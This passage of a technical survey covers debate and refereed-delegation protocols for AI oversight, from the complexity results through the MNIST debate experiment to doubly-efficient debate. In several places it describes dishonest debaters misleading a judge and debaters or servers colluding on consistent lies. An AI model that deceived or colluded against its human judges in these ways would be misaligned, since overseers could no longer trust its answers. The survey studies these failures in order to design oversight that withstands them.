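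- With one round, meaning one question to each prover and one answer back, the verifier can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE.
- With polynomially many rounds, it can decide exactly the problems in EXP.

According to *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers*, little was known about the cases in between.

Private messages make a game harder to solve. Suppose two players each choose a bit, and one wins if the bits match while the other wins if they differ. Whoever chooses second always wins if the choices are public, but if both are secret, neither player can do better than flip a coin and win half the time. A machine with polynomial memory can solve a public game by working out the value of each position from the positions that can follow. With private messages, a player can't tell some positions apart and has to use the same strategy in all of them, so the machine can no longer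 treat each position separately. As Feigenbaum notes, even a strategy without randomness can be exponentially long, since it needs a reply for every situation the player might face. Koller and Megiddo showed that exponential time is enough to solve such a game.

More surprisingly, the verifier can make use of this difficulty. When two provers disagree about a long computation that uses little memory, each can write out the computation's complete state at the halfway point, and the verifier can narrow the dispute to one half. An exponential-time computation may use exponential memory, in which case its state is too long to write out for the verifier. Feige and Kilian overcame this by combining private questions with the algebra used to prove IP = PSPACE. The verifier can then decide, in polynomially many rounds, the same class of problems that Chandra and colleagues had matched with exponentially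 long games. The proof relies on that algebra, so it does not carry over to a judge modelled as an oracle.

Two competing provers, like two isolated ones, can settle questions that no polynomial-time algorithm can answer alone, because P is provably different from EXP. Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor found that competing provers are as powerful as isolated ones, and can settle any question in NEXP, if the prover arguing for "yes" cannot remember earlier questions and its opponent can. A prover with no memory has to answer each question separately, much like an isolated prover.

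### Judging a debate from a few bits

Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995), in *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions*, returned to public arguments and asked how much of an argument the verifier has to read. They imagine a voter who has time for only a few sound bites of a political debate, which are enough to judge it if the candidates use the right format.

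For every problem in PSPACE, they constructed a debate of polynomial length in which the verifier flips about $\log n$ coins and reads a fixed number of bits, however long the debate. If the answer is "yes", the player arguing for it can always win. If it is "no", the opponent can hold that player's chance of winning to 1/2 or less, and the verifier can lower this further by repeating its check with new coin flips.

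The players write each message in an error-correcting code, which spreads every part of the message over many bits. In the last round, the player arguing for "yes" adds a proof in the format of the PCP theorem. It shows either that a verifier who read everything would have declared that player the winner, or that the opponent failed to encode its messages properly. If neither is true, a fixed share of the bits will contain errors, so a small random sample will probably include one.

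The players must write out the whole debate, even though the verifier never reads most of it. Condon and colleagues guaranteed only that the debate's length was polynomial. *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates*, by Drucker, reduced it to roughly the size of the circuit needed to judge the ordinary debate.

### An opponent who knows the strategy

In *Alternation in Interaction*, Kiwi, Lund and colleagues (1995) studied one-round games in which the second prover knows the first prover's strategy in advance. They found that the verifier can use this knowledge to check the first prover.

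The protocol starts from a test, such as the clause-and-variable game, for two isolated allies. The first prover claims that two such allies could pass it.

1. The verifier generates the two questions it would have asked the allies. It picks one at random and asks the first prover for that ally's answer.
2. It sends both questions to the second prover, who has to report what the first prover would have answered to each.
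3. It accepts the claim if the second prover has misreported the answer it already knows, or if the two reported answers pass the original test.

If the claim is true, the first prover answers as successful allies would, so the second prover must misreport at least one answer to make the test fail. It doesn't know which answer the verifier already has, so the verifier catches it with probability at least 1/2. If the claim is false, the second prover reports both answers truthfully, and the verifier accepts only as often as it would have accepted two dishonest allies. Kiwi and colleagues use a form of repetition to make both kinds of error small.

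These systems cover exactly NEXP. If the verifier flips only about $\log n$ coins and the answers have a fixed length, they cover NP. The second prover's knowledge is essential, because when the provers may choose their strategies at random, the second prover knows only how likely each answer is, and systems with these limits on coins and answer length can decide only problems in P.

### Refereed delegation

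The provers described so far may need exponential time. Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum wanted a protocol for servers that have only run a program. In *Refereed delegation of computation*, a client with little computing power gives the same job to several servers and is sure to get the correct answer if at least one of them is honest.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) explains the main idea. If two servers start a program in the same state and finish in different ones, they must agree on the state before some step but disagree on the state after it. The client, acting as referee, can find that step by binary search.

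For example, suppose the program starts with 1 and doubles it eight times. The first server reports 256 and the second reports 264. The referee asks for the number after four steps, and both report 16, so the dispute lies in the second half. After six steps, the first reports 64 and the second 66. After five steps, both report 32. The referee doubles 32 itself and gets 64, so the second server is wrong.

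Each question halves the stretch of computation in dispute. For a program of $2^{30}$ steps, about a billion, the referee needs 30 rounds and then carries out one step. No matter how a dishonest server answers, the search ends at a step where the two servers agree on the starting state and disagree on the result, and the honest server's result is correct.

The state of a real program includes everything in its memory, which can be many gigabytes, so the servers send a cryptographic hash of each state instead. A hash is a short fingerprint, and finding two states with the same hash is infeasible. With 32-byte hashes, each server sends less than a kilobyte over the 30 rounds.

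The fingerprint also commits the server to its earlier answer. If the servers in the doubling example had sent only vague descriptions of their states, the dishonest server could have claimed, when the referee reached the sixth step, that its number after five steps was 33, which doubles to 66. It cannot do this after sending the fingerprint of 32. Servers usually build the fingerprint with a Merkle tree, a hierarchy of hashes that lets them reveal only the few memory cells a step uses and prove that those cells belong to the committed state.

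Soundness now depends on the hash function, but some protocols avoid this. *Two 1-Round Protocols for Delegation of Computation* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) gives a one-round protocol that needs no cryptographic assumption, for computations that can be expressed as sufficiently regular circuits. Kol and Raz independently found a similar result and showed how communication falls as rounds are added. For a circuit of size $s$ and depth $d$, their $r$-round protocol uses about $d^{1/r}$ bits of communication, times a power of $\log s$. The single-prover protocol of Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum takes about $d$ rounds, so a second prover greatly reduces interaction for deep circuits.

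### What happens if no server is honest

The guarantee fails if every server is dishonest. If they all report the same wrong answer, there is no dispute and the client accepts it. Arun and colleagues note that if they report different wrong answers, the referee can expose all but one server, and then accepts the remaining server's answer. A majority vote would need most of the servers to be honest, while refereed delegation needs only one, but the client still has to choose servers that are unlikely to collude or to suffer the same fault. Two servers in one data centre might be a poor choice. Collusion is also a concern in AI debate when the same training produces both debaters.

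Payment can give the servers a reason to disagree. Blockchains suit this because they can hold deposits and run a smart contract, a program that carries out an agreement automatically. Computation on a blockchain is expensive, so it helps that the referee does very little. *Refereed Delegation of Computation Using Smart Contracts* uses this approach in protocols for two or more servers. Arun and colleagues trace "optimistic rollups" such as Arbitrum and Optimism to the same idea. These systems process transactions outside the main blockchain and treat the results as correct unless someone disputes them.

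### Disputes about machine learning

Arun and colleagues adapted refereed delegation for training and running neural networks. A cryptographic proof can verify such work with a single server, but producing the proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as the work itself. For a network with 125 million parameters, proving a single training step takes about 15 minutes.

The Verde system narrows a dispute in two phases. In the first, the servers save checkpoints during training, and the referee compares fingerprints to find the first interval in which they diverge. The servers then rerun that interval with more closely spaced checkpoints, and repeat this until they reach a single training step. With 20 checkpoints at each level, the reruns add less than 6% to the work. Sending 20 fingerprints at once is quicker in practice than a strict binary search. In the second phase, the referee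 compares fingerprints for each operation within the step, such as a matrix multiplication, and recomputes only the first one in dispute. This takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

Two honest servers also have to get exactly the same result, which ordinary hardware does not ensure. Computers round after each addition, so the order matters. For example, $(10^{20} - 10^{20}) + 1$ gives 1, but $10^{20} + (-10^{20} + 1)$ gives 0 because the 1 is lost in rounding. Different graphics processors add in different orders, and an honest server could lose a dispute for this reason alone. Arun and colleagues wrote a library that fixes the order. On one type of processor, it made training 67% slower for a Llama model with a billion parameters and 312% slower for the much smaller DistilBERT. Even with a second server repeating the work, the total computation was less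 than ten times that of running the program once. The 2025 version worked only when each server used a single graphics processor, but developers usually train large models on many at once.

### Choosing the better of two models

Refereed delegation checks whether a server ran a known program correctly. In *Refereed Learning*, Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2025) consider a verifier who has two finished models and wants to know which is more accurate. Their example is software that predicts how proteins interact, where checking one prediction may require making the proteins in a laboratory and imaging them. Estimating a model's error rate to within 0.1 percentage points by ordinary sampling would take on the order of a million such checks.

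With two competing provers, one of them honest, the verifier needs to check the truth on only one input. Suppose the models take inputs of $d$ bits and each answer is either right or wrong. For any $\varepsilon > 0$, the protocol selects, with high probability, a model whose error rate is at most $1+\varepsilon$ times that of the better one. If the better model is wrong on one input in a million and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the selected model is wrong on at most 1.1 in a million. With a single prover, the verifier would have to check the truth on nearly all $2^d$ possible inputs to achieve this.

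Only inputs on which the models disagree can affect the comparison, and a random sample of about $1 + 1/\varepsilon^2$ of these is enough. They may be extremely rare, so the verifier relies on the provers to find them. It fixes an order for the disagreements and asks for the one at a random position. To check the answer, the verifier needs to know how many disagreements come before that input, and it settles this by another halving search. One prover states the total count and the count in each half of the inputs. If the total is false, at least one of the half counts must be false too, and the other prover points to it. After $d$ rounds, the claim concerns a single input, which the verifier can test on both models.

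Each prover then reports what it claims is the correct answer for each input in the sample. The first time they disagree, the verifier runs the experiment itself, finds out which prover is lying, and believes the other from then on. If both report the same false answer, the verifier never checks it.

The verifier's work is polynomial in $d$, but the provers may need exponential time to count the disagreements. Canetti and colleagues proved that this is largely unavoidable, because provers that always ran in polynomial time would give a fast way to tell satisfiable formulas from unsatisfiable ones. The provers can be efficient in special cases, such as when each model depends on only about $\log d$ known input bits. When some mistakes are worse than others, the guarantee weakens from a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ to $3+\varepsilon$.

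The proofs assume that one prover follows the protocol. Canetti and colleagues think the guarantees often still hold when both provers are only trying to win. As evidence, they cite the commercial use of one of the refereed delegation protocols among competing agents who are paid to be truthful.

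## Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018: debate before a human judge

Refereed delegation works for disputes about programs, where each step has one correct result that the client can compute. There is no such program for a question like whether to interview a particular job applicant. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed using a person as the referee and using that person's verdicts to train the provers.

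Irving and colleagues started from the problem of training AI systems on tasks whose results people can't reliably judge. If a person can do a task, the system can learn by imitation. If the person can't do the task but can recognise a good result, as with a robot learning to do a backflip, the system can learn from the person's ratings. They compare these two cases to P and NP. In harder cases, the result may contain a flaw that the person would miss. A second system could point out the flaw, but the person might also miss an error in its criticism, or in the reply to that criticism. In a debate, the two systems keep responding to each other until they reach a point the person can judge.

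### The rules and an example

1. Both debaters see the question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A person reads the debate and picks the winner.
5. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one debater gains, the other loses.

The judge gets an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Both debaters can be copies of one model that learns by playing against itself, as AlphaZero did with Go. This keeps them equally strong. A much stronger debater might tell lies that its opponent could not refute. After training, the model can give its opening answer without a debate. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both seem honest, but the two could then collude on a consistent set of lies.

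In their example, the judge asks where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. If the judge can reliably compare any two destinations, one reply is enough to test this answer, because Bob will name a better place if there is one. Alice can therefore win only by opening with the best destination. But the judge may not know every relevant fact. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side resigns because it can say nothing more that would change the judge's mind. The judge's confidence is a poor guide to when to stop, since the judge might have felt sure of Bali after the second statement and of Alaska after the third.

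Alice may not switch to Hawaii halfway through. Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska, so Bob should win if she switches. Similarly, a debater who made several points loses if the opponent refutes one of them, whereas speakers in ordinary debating competitions lose marks for leaving arguments unanswered. These rules keep the debate short by restricting it to a single line through all the possible arguments. The judge relies on each debater to choose its strongest objection at every turn. Irving and colleagues compare the judge to an amateur watching two Go professionals. The amateur can't evaluate the moves but can see who won, which is evidence of who played better.

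### DEBATE = PSPACE

To find out what debate could achieve in principle, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm $H$ and gave the debaters unlimited computing power. Given a question $q$, Alice argues for "yes" and Bob for "no". $H$ reads $q$ and the whole debate, then outputs 1 if Alice wins and 0 if Bob does.

If only Alice speaks, the answer is "yes" when there is a statement $x$ that $H$ accepts, which is the definition of NP. If Bob may reply, Alice needs an $x$ that $H$ accepts whatever Bob says. With $n$ statements each, the condition becomes

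$$\exists x_1\,\forall y_1\,\exists x_2\,\forall y_2\cdots\exists x_n\,\forall y_n:\; H(q,x_1,y_1,\ldots,x_n,y_n)=1.$$

Alice chooses the value of each $x$ and Bob chooses the value of each $y$, in the order of the formula, and both see all earlier choices.

The formula is true exactly when Alice can force a win. Before Bob's last statement, either $H$ will output 1 whatever he says, and Alice has won, or he can make a statement that makes it output 0. One move earlier, either Alice can make a statement that leaves Bob no winning reply, or he has a winning reply to every statement she could make. Working back to the first move in this way shows that one of the two has a winning strategy for the whole game, so Bob has one when the formula is false.

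We still have to show that formulas of this kind, with polynomially many variables, express exactly the problems in PSPACE. Take a machine whose complete state fits in $m$ bits, where $m$ is polynomial in the length of the question. It has at most $2^m$ states, so if it ever finishes, it does so within $2^m$ steps, and we assume it then stays in its final state. Alice claims that after $2^m$ steps the machine is in its "yes" state.

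Alice and Bob test the claim by repeatedly halving the machine's run, as in refereed delegation, except that Bob picks the half and the judge $H$ does nothing until the end. Alice writes down the machine's state at the halfway point, Bob picks the first or second half, and they repeat this on the half he picked. After $m$ rounds a single step remains, and $H$ checks it against the machine's program.

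If Alice's claim is true, she writes the real halfway state each time and Bob never finds a false half. If it is false, at least one half is false whatever state she writes, and Bob picks a false one. Alice's states are the $x$ variables and Bob's picks are the $y$ variables, so every problem in PSPACE has a debate.

Conversely, every problem that debate can decide is in PSPACE. A machine with polynomial memory can work out who wins by going through all possible debates branch by branch, as in the proof that PSPACE contains IP.

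Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer had already shown that games of this length correspond to PSPACE. Irving and colleagues contributed the interpretation, in which $H$ stands for a person and machine learning finds the statements. They call the result an analogy and do not expect trainable models to solve everything in PSPACE.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei illustrate debate with the problem of counting primes. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. She has to split her total, and says there are four below 8 and three from 8 to 15. The first number is right, so Bob challenges the second. Alice says there is one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob again challenges the upper range. Two more challenges lead to the claim that 15 is prime, which the judge can check. The judge has done four additions and one primality test. Counting the primes among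 all numbers of up to 100 bits would take 100 challenges.

### Why the proof relativises

The proof doesn't depend on how $H$ reaches its verdict. If $H$ can query an oracle, Alice and Bob still choose the values of the same variables, and $H$ still judges only the debate they had. The machine that goes through all the debates can make the same queries as $H$ at the end of each one. If the machine in dispute also uses the oracle, the last remaining step may be a query, which $H$ can repeat. As long as the queries have polynomial length, DEBATE = PSPACE holds relative to every oracle.

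IP = PSPACE does not hold relative to every oracle, and the prime-counting game helps to explain why debate is different. Drucker describes an interactive proof with one prover as a debate in which the second player's statements are random. Suppose Bob picked his halves by flipping a coin. Alice could hide her error in one number, and Bob would choose the half containing it with probability 1/2 each time. He would catch her after four rounds with probability 1/16, or $1/2^n$ for numbers of up to $n$ bits. Random challenges work in Shamir's proof because the algebra turns a false claim into a polynomial that is wrong almost everywhere. That algebra fails with an arbitrary oracle, but debate doesn't need it because the opponent knows where the error is and can choose the half that contains it.

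*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) says that all earlier theoretical work on debate models human judgment as an oracle. This helps the debaters, because they can also query the oracle and learn in advance how the judge would answer any question.

### The MNIST experiment

In 2018 language models were too weak to hold a useful debate, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. The debaters saw the whole image and the judge saw only a few pixels, to represent debaters who know more than the judge.

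Each judge was an ordinary neural network for recognising images. Irving and colleagues trained one beforehand on images showing only six pixels, chosen at random from those that were not black, and another on images showing four. On test images with random pixels, the six-pixel judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time and the four-pixel judge 48.2%. The researchers then left the judges unchanged, because training them together with the debaters would have required knowing the right answers during the game, and debate is meant for cases where nobody knows them.

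Irving, Christiano and Amodei made one debater honest and the other a liar. Before revealing any pixels, the honest debater declared the true digit and the liar declared a false one. They then took turns revealing one non-black pixel at a time until the judge had seen six in one version of the experiment, or four in the other. A debater could choose pixels to mislead the judge but could not misreport them. The debater whose digit the judge rated more likely won, regardless of how the judge rated the other eight digits.

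Both debaters used Monte Carlo tree search, a method that explores many possible continuations of a game, rather than a trained model. They ran 10,000 trials per move and had full access to the judge's ratings. For each image, the program played separate games for all nine possible lies, and the liar won the image if any lie succeeded. Irving and colleagues averaged three games for each lie to reduce the effect of chance.

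They also tried a harder version in which the liar did not declare a digit. The judge chose among all ten digits, and the liar won if the judge chose any wrong one. The table gives the judge's accuracy in per cent, averaged over games where the honest debater moved first and games where it moved second.

| Pixels shown | Random pixels | Debate, liar declares nothing | Debate, liar declares a digit |
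|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2 | 59.7 | 85.2 |
| 6 | 59.4 | 74.4 | 88.9 |

The rise from 59.4% to 88.9% combines two changes. The debaters select the pixels, which were previously random, and the liar must commit to one digit, so the judge chooses between two digits instead of ten. The middle column shows the effect of the first change alone, a gain of 15 points with six pixels and 11.5 with four. The remaining 14.5 and 25.5 points come from making the liar commit, since a liar who hasn't committed can wait to see which wrong digit best fits the pixels. Moving second also helped, especially without declarations. In that case, with six pixels, the honest debater won 81.5% of the time when it moved second and 67.4% when it moved first.

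The experiment shows that this judge does better when an honest and a dishonest debater take turns choosing the pixels than when the pixels are randomly selected. It didn't test a single debater who chose all the pixels, so it doesn't show what the second debater adds. Because the search could consult the judge directly, the results approximate ideal play and don't show whether two models would learn to play this way.

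Most of the successful lies were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Passing off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9 was particularly easy. Irving and colleagues blame the rule against revealing black pixels, which stopped the honest debater from refuting an 8 by showing black where the 8 would have a stroke. A small restriction on what debaters may reveal can therefore make certain lies harder to refute.

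The limit on the number of pixels can do the same. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) analyses debates in which the players can only reveal facts. If each debater may reveal $N$ facts and the answer depends on at most $N$, an honest debater can reveal all of them without help. If the answer depends on $N+1$ facts, the opponent can withhold the last one. The judge then has only a 50% chance of being right when the question is whether an even number of the facts are true, and for some questions the error can be as large as possible.

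Debaters need to reveal much less when they can also make claims. Irving and colleagues built a website where two people argue about whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal one pixel to the judge. Suppose Alice truthfully says that a spot is the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to argue for a dog, says it is a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would also be green just above or below the spot. They continue until they disagree about the colour of one pixel, and Alice reveals it. If Bob doesn't use his own pixel to challenge a claim about a colour, he has in effect accepted it. The honest player usually won in informal games, but the researchers left a proper experiment for later.

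### What the proposal assumes

The paper's central claim is that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". When the debaters have unlimited computing power and $H$ makes no mistakes, this follows from the proof, because the side with the true answer has a winning strategy. Irving and colleagues say that whether it holds for people and trained models is an empirical question. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) questions whether it holds for statements that are hard to fact-check.

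Irving and colleagues describe a case where debate may fail. Suppose Alice reports the result of a simulation with a random element at every step. She can choose the random events so that each step looks plausible on its own while the final outcome is extremely unlikely. Bob can object to the overall result, but he may have no single step to point to. Fixing the random numbers in advance makes the theorem hold again, but Irving and colleagues doubt that real models could learn to play the resulting game.

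A second assumption is that the judge decides the last step correctly. The 2018 paper describes a debate about a mathematical proof thousands of pages long. Alice says that a lemma contains the first mistake, Bob says that it follows from an earlier theorem, and they narrow the dispute to one inference. The judge may not know what its terms mean but can still see whether the conclusion follows. Irving and colleagues expected readers to feel uneasy about this and did not know whether people are good at such checks. People also tend to accept an argument because they like its conclusion. If both debaters take for granted a premise that the judge rejects, they may never debate it. The theorem implies that debate works for any judge above some level of ability, but whether people reach that level is unknown. Irving and colleagues thought that successful lies "could be disastrous" but that a judge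 who couldn't decide would do little harm.

The third assumption is optimal play, which training can only approximate. The hope is that training leads to a Nash equilibrium, where neither debater can do better by changing strategy alone, and that both debaters are honest there. Irving and colleagues describe how training could instead go in cycles, in which both debaters learn to be honest, then forget how to expose lies because they no longer encounter any, and one of them starts lying again and wins for a while. Training against older versions of the opponent sometimes prevents such cycles, but it isn't guaranteed to.

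### How much the judge has to read

The theorem requires only that the judge run in polynomial time, which could still be far too long for a person. For a question of a million bits, $n^2$ steps is a trillion. The 2018 paper suggested training a model to predict the human verdict and using it to judge most debates. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) instead studies how little the judge can read. It defines the Debate Query Complexity of a yes-or-no problem as the smallest number of bits of the question and the debate that the judge must read to decide correctly, however long the debate is.

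Their main tool is cross-examination, which goes back to work at OpenAI in 2019 that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe in *Writeup*. One prover writes out a whole computation, the other points to one step, and the verifier checks only that step. For example, suppose a circuit has $2^{20}$ (1,048,576) gates, each combining two bits into one. A circuit of this size can compute whether a string of 1,048,577 bits contains an odd number of 1s. Alice claims that the number of 1s in one such string is even, so the circuit should output 0.

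1. Alice writes down the output of every gate.
2. Bob names one gate by its number, which takes 20 bits because there are $2^{20}$ gates.
3. The verifier reads those 20 bits, then the value Alice gave for that gate and the values of its two inputs. If an input comes straight from the question, the verifier reads it there.
4. Bob wins if the gate's value doesn't follow from its inputs, or if he has named the final gate and Alice's own value for it is 1. Otherwise Alice wins.

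The verifier has read $20 + 1 + 2 = 23$ bits. If Alice is right and has computed every gate correctly, Bob has no faulty gate to name. If she is wrong, she has either written 1 for the final gate, which contradicts her claim, or computed some gate incorrectly, because computing every gate correctly gives the right output. Bob names a faulty gate and wins. In general, a circuit of $s$ gates takes $\log_2 s + 3$ bits.

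Alternatively, the players can walk back through the circuit from the output, choosing one wire at each level. The verifier then reads one bit per level and one bit of the question. This requires reading fewer bits for shallow circuits, but if the $2^{20}$ gates were arranged in 1,000 levels, it would take 1,001.

No protocol could settle the example if the verifier read fewer than 21 bits. A verifier that reads $\ell$ bits, choosing each based on the previous ones, has fewer than $2^\ell$ positions it could read. All 1,048,577 bits of the question affect the answer, so the verifier must be able to read any of them. Reading 20 bits is not enough, because $2^{20}$ is only 1,048,576.

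Alice and Bob can also use cross-examination on the judge's calculation. Suppose a debate of any kind ends with a judge who would read the whole transcript and carry out a long calculation. Alice can write out that calculation as well, and Bob can point to one gate in it. If the judge's circuit has $n^c$ gates, where $n$ is the length of the question, the verifier reads $c\log_2 n + 3$ bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that a million-bit question needs only about 20 queries however complex the problem is, but that is the lower limit. The number that cross-examination guarantees depends on the size of the judge's circuit. For a million-bit question, the verifier reads about 43 bits if the circuit has $n^2$ gates and about 63 if it has $n^3$.

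This leads to their main theorem, that the problems a verifier can decide with $O(\log n)$ queries are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. A problem is in this class if a machine can solve it with polynomial memory and a polynomial-length hint that is the same for all questions of a given length. The hint is necessary because each circuit handles questions of only one length, and there may be no single procedure for building circuits for different lengths.

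One half of the proof combines the results above. Every problem in PSPACE/poly has a debate with a polynomial-size circuit as the judge, and cross-examination reduces the amount the judge reads to $O(\log n)$.

For the other half, suppose the verifier reads at most $a\log_2 n$ bits. The number of places where it might look is below $2^{a\log_2 n} = n^a$, which is polynomial. The hint can therefore be a table of polynomial size that lists where the verifier looks next after each possible series of answers and what verdict it gives at the end. The debate may be extremely long, but the players can leave out every round that the verifier never reads, which is most of them. An honest player imagines some reply from its opponent in each missing round and continues with its winning strategy. The shortened debate has polynomial length and a polynomial-time judge, so a machine with polynomial memory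 can decide it.

The logarithm is consistent with the debates of Condon and colleagues, in which the verifier reads a fixed number of bits however long the debate is, because the two results count different things. Condon and colleagues give the verifier the whole question and count only the bits it reads from the debate. In the example with 1,048,577 bits, such a verifier could count the 1s by itself and read nothing of the debate, so its total would be zero. The 2026 measure would count every bit of the question it looked at.

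Their verifier also flips coins and may err, but this does not explain the gap. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that if every bit of the question matters, a randomised verifier that is wrong up to a third of the time must still read at least $\log_2 n - 3$ bits. For each bit of the question, they constructed a debate in which both players argue as well as possible and only that bit determines who is right, so a verifier that doesn't read it cannot tell which player is right.

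A human judge who reads only a few bits may still have a lot of work to do. In the circuit example, 20 of the 23 bits only identify where to look, and the check is trivial. But when the disputed step is a question of human judgment, answering it may take much longer than reading it, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how to count such questions. Their theorem also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) had already relaxed this assumption by using cross-examination.

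## Doubly-efficient debate, 2023: an honest prover with limited computing power

In the 2018 debate, Alice defends a claim about a machine by writing down the machine's state halfway through its run. If the state has 100 bits, the run may last $2^{100}$ steps, and a computer performing a billion billion steps per second would need about 20,000 years to get halfway. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, offers protocols that keep the honest side's work feasible. Without such a limit, an honest language model might have to search through every possible solution to win, and a liar who didn't need to search would have the advantage.

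### The model

The model covers tasks that people could check in full if they had the time. A person following written instructions, $M$, could reach a yes-or-no answer about an input $x$ in $T$ steps. Some steps require human judgment, which the model represents as queries to an oracle. Alice argues that the answer is "yes" and Bob argues that it is "no".

The debater who is right must be able to win with little more computation than it takes to carry out the instructions once, even if the other debater has unlimited computing power. The verifier should need far less computation, and the number of questions it asks people should not grow with $T$. A protocol that meets these requirements is called doubly efficient, a term from earlier work on delegating computation to a single prover.

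Completeness here means that if the answer is "yes" and Alice follows the protocol, she wins with probability at least $c$ whatever Bob does. Soundness means that if the answer is "no" and Bob follows the protocol, Alice wins with probability at most $s$ whatever she does. The definition requires $c > 1/2 > s$.

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026), which proposes single-prover alternatives, objects that debate assumes two equally able models, one of them truthful. The 2023 theorems do require one debater to argue for the true answer, but they don't require equal ability, because the honest debater only has to be able to carry out the instructions.

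When the verifier queries the oracle, it asks an actual person. The debaters instead predict what a person would say, using what they learned in training, and they may lie about their predictions. Only the verifier's queries take human time. After training, the debates continue without people, and users accept Alice's answer unless Bob objects.

### When every judgment has one right answer

The simplest case assumes that anyone asked the same question would give the same answer. Halving the run still works, and it is now practical for Alice because the run has only $T$ steps. She carries out the instructions once and can then report any halfway state. For 10,000 steps, the debate takes 14 rounds, after which the verifier checks a single step. But the verifier has to read every state Alice reports, and each one includes everything in the machine's memory.

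Cross-examination avoids this. Alice now includes her prediction for each human judgment in her transcript, and the verifier asks a person at most one question to check the step Bob names.

When the true answer is "no", Bob needs only limited computing power to find a mistake in Alice's transcript. He carries out the instructions himself and names the first entry where her transcript differs from his. All the earlier entries match, so her entry cannot follow from them. Unlimited computing power doesn't help Alice, because no correct transcript ends in "yes".

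The theorem covers any problem that a machine with an oracle can decide in $T$ steps. If each oracle query is at most $l$ bits long, the honest debater always wins and needs $O(T\log T)$ time, while the verifier needs $O(l\log T)$ time and a constant number of oracle queries. The factor of $\log T$ comes from keeping track of positions in the transcript.

### A contract that needs 10,000 judgments

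The paper's main example is a language model that drafts laws or contracts. Small mistakes can be expensive, and Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras cite a misplaced comma that cost the US government $38.4 million. Training the model requires judging each draft, but having lawyers read every line would cost far too much.

Suppose a contract has 2,000 clauses, and the instructions are to answer five questions about each, such as whether it protects the client if the supplier cancels, and to approve the contract only if all 10,000 answers are "yes". Alice says the contract passes and writes down 10,000 predicted answers. Bob makes his own predictions and disagrees about number 7,318, the third question about clause 1,464. The verifier asks a lawyer only that question. If the lawyer answers "no", Bob wins and the contract fails. Otherwise, Alice wins.

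The lawyer has made one judgment instead of 10,000, and would still make only one if the contract needed a million. Training on 100 such drafts would take at most 100 judgments, whereas reviewing them in full would take a million. Each debater still has to make all 10,000 predictions. The amount the verifier reads does grow a little, at the logarithmic rate that Brown-Cohen and colleagues established in 2026.

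Bob helps the verifier by finding the mistake. Without him, a verifier who checked steps at random would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a single mistake on the first try, and would have to check 9,900 steps to have a 99% chance of finding it.

The example also relies on each question being short. If the lawyer can't judge clause 1,464 without reading the definitions in twenty other clauses, those definitions have to be part of the question. In the worst case, the question includes the whole contract, and the lawyer's single judgment takes as long as reading it.

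Both debaters also have to predict human judgments accurately. If Alice and Bob both wrongly expect a lawyer to approve a clause, Bob doesn't challenge it and the contract passes. Two copies of the same AI model could easily share such a mistake. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras acknowledge that they may overestimate the accuracy of AI systems in their theoretical model, and leave open whether approximately correct predictions would be enough. They also leave open what happens when the people the verifier asks are wrong about some questions, since a dishonest debater could build its case on those.

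### When people disagree

Lawyers often disagree about whether a clause is clear. The paper's main theorem therefore treats each judgment as random, as if the verifier asked a randomly chosen person for an opinion.

Alice can no longer simply write down an answer to each question. Wherever people disagree, she could choose the answer that suited her, and no single choice would look wrong. Irving, Christiano and Amodei had described the same problem in 2018 for simulations with random events. In the 2023 protocol, Alice instead states how likely each answer is, and the two debaters then choose the answer together by a coin flip that neither controls. For each step:

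1. Alice states a probability $\hat p$ that the next entry in the transcript is 1, given the entries it depends on.
2. Alice and Bob each supply a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's.
3. They add the two numbers and drop the whole part. The next entry is 1 if the result is at most $\hat p$, and 0 otherwise.
4. Bob may stop the debate and challenge $\hat p$. The verifier then puts that question to many randomly chosen people. Bob wins if the share answering 1 is too far from $\hat p$, and otherwise Alice wins.

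If Bob never stops the debate, the last entry decides the debate's outcome. Suppose Alice states a probability of 0.75 and the two debaters pick the numbers 0.62 and 0.71, which add up to 1.33. The fractional part, 0.33, is below 0.75, so the entry is 1. As long as one debater picks its number at random, the fractional part is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

If Alice saw Bob's number before choosing hers, she could produce any result she liked. To prevent this, the protocol takes the numbers from separate copies of the debaters that cannot communicate. With language models, this can mean running a second copy or deleting the earlier messages from the model's context. The protocol therefore needs the kind of isolation that Ben-Or and colleagues used for cooperating provers, even though Alice and Bob are competing.

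Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras give the example of a researcher who wants to combine all studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. The instructions exclude any study with a clear methodological flaw, and deciding whether a study has one takes judgment. Alice leaves out a study and predicts that three quarters of people would say it has such a flaw. If Bob challenges her, the verifier asks a sample of people, and Alice wins if the share who say so is close enough to her prediction.

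### How sensitive the answer may be

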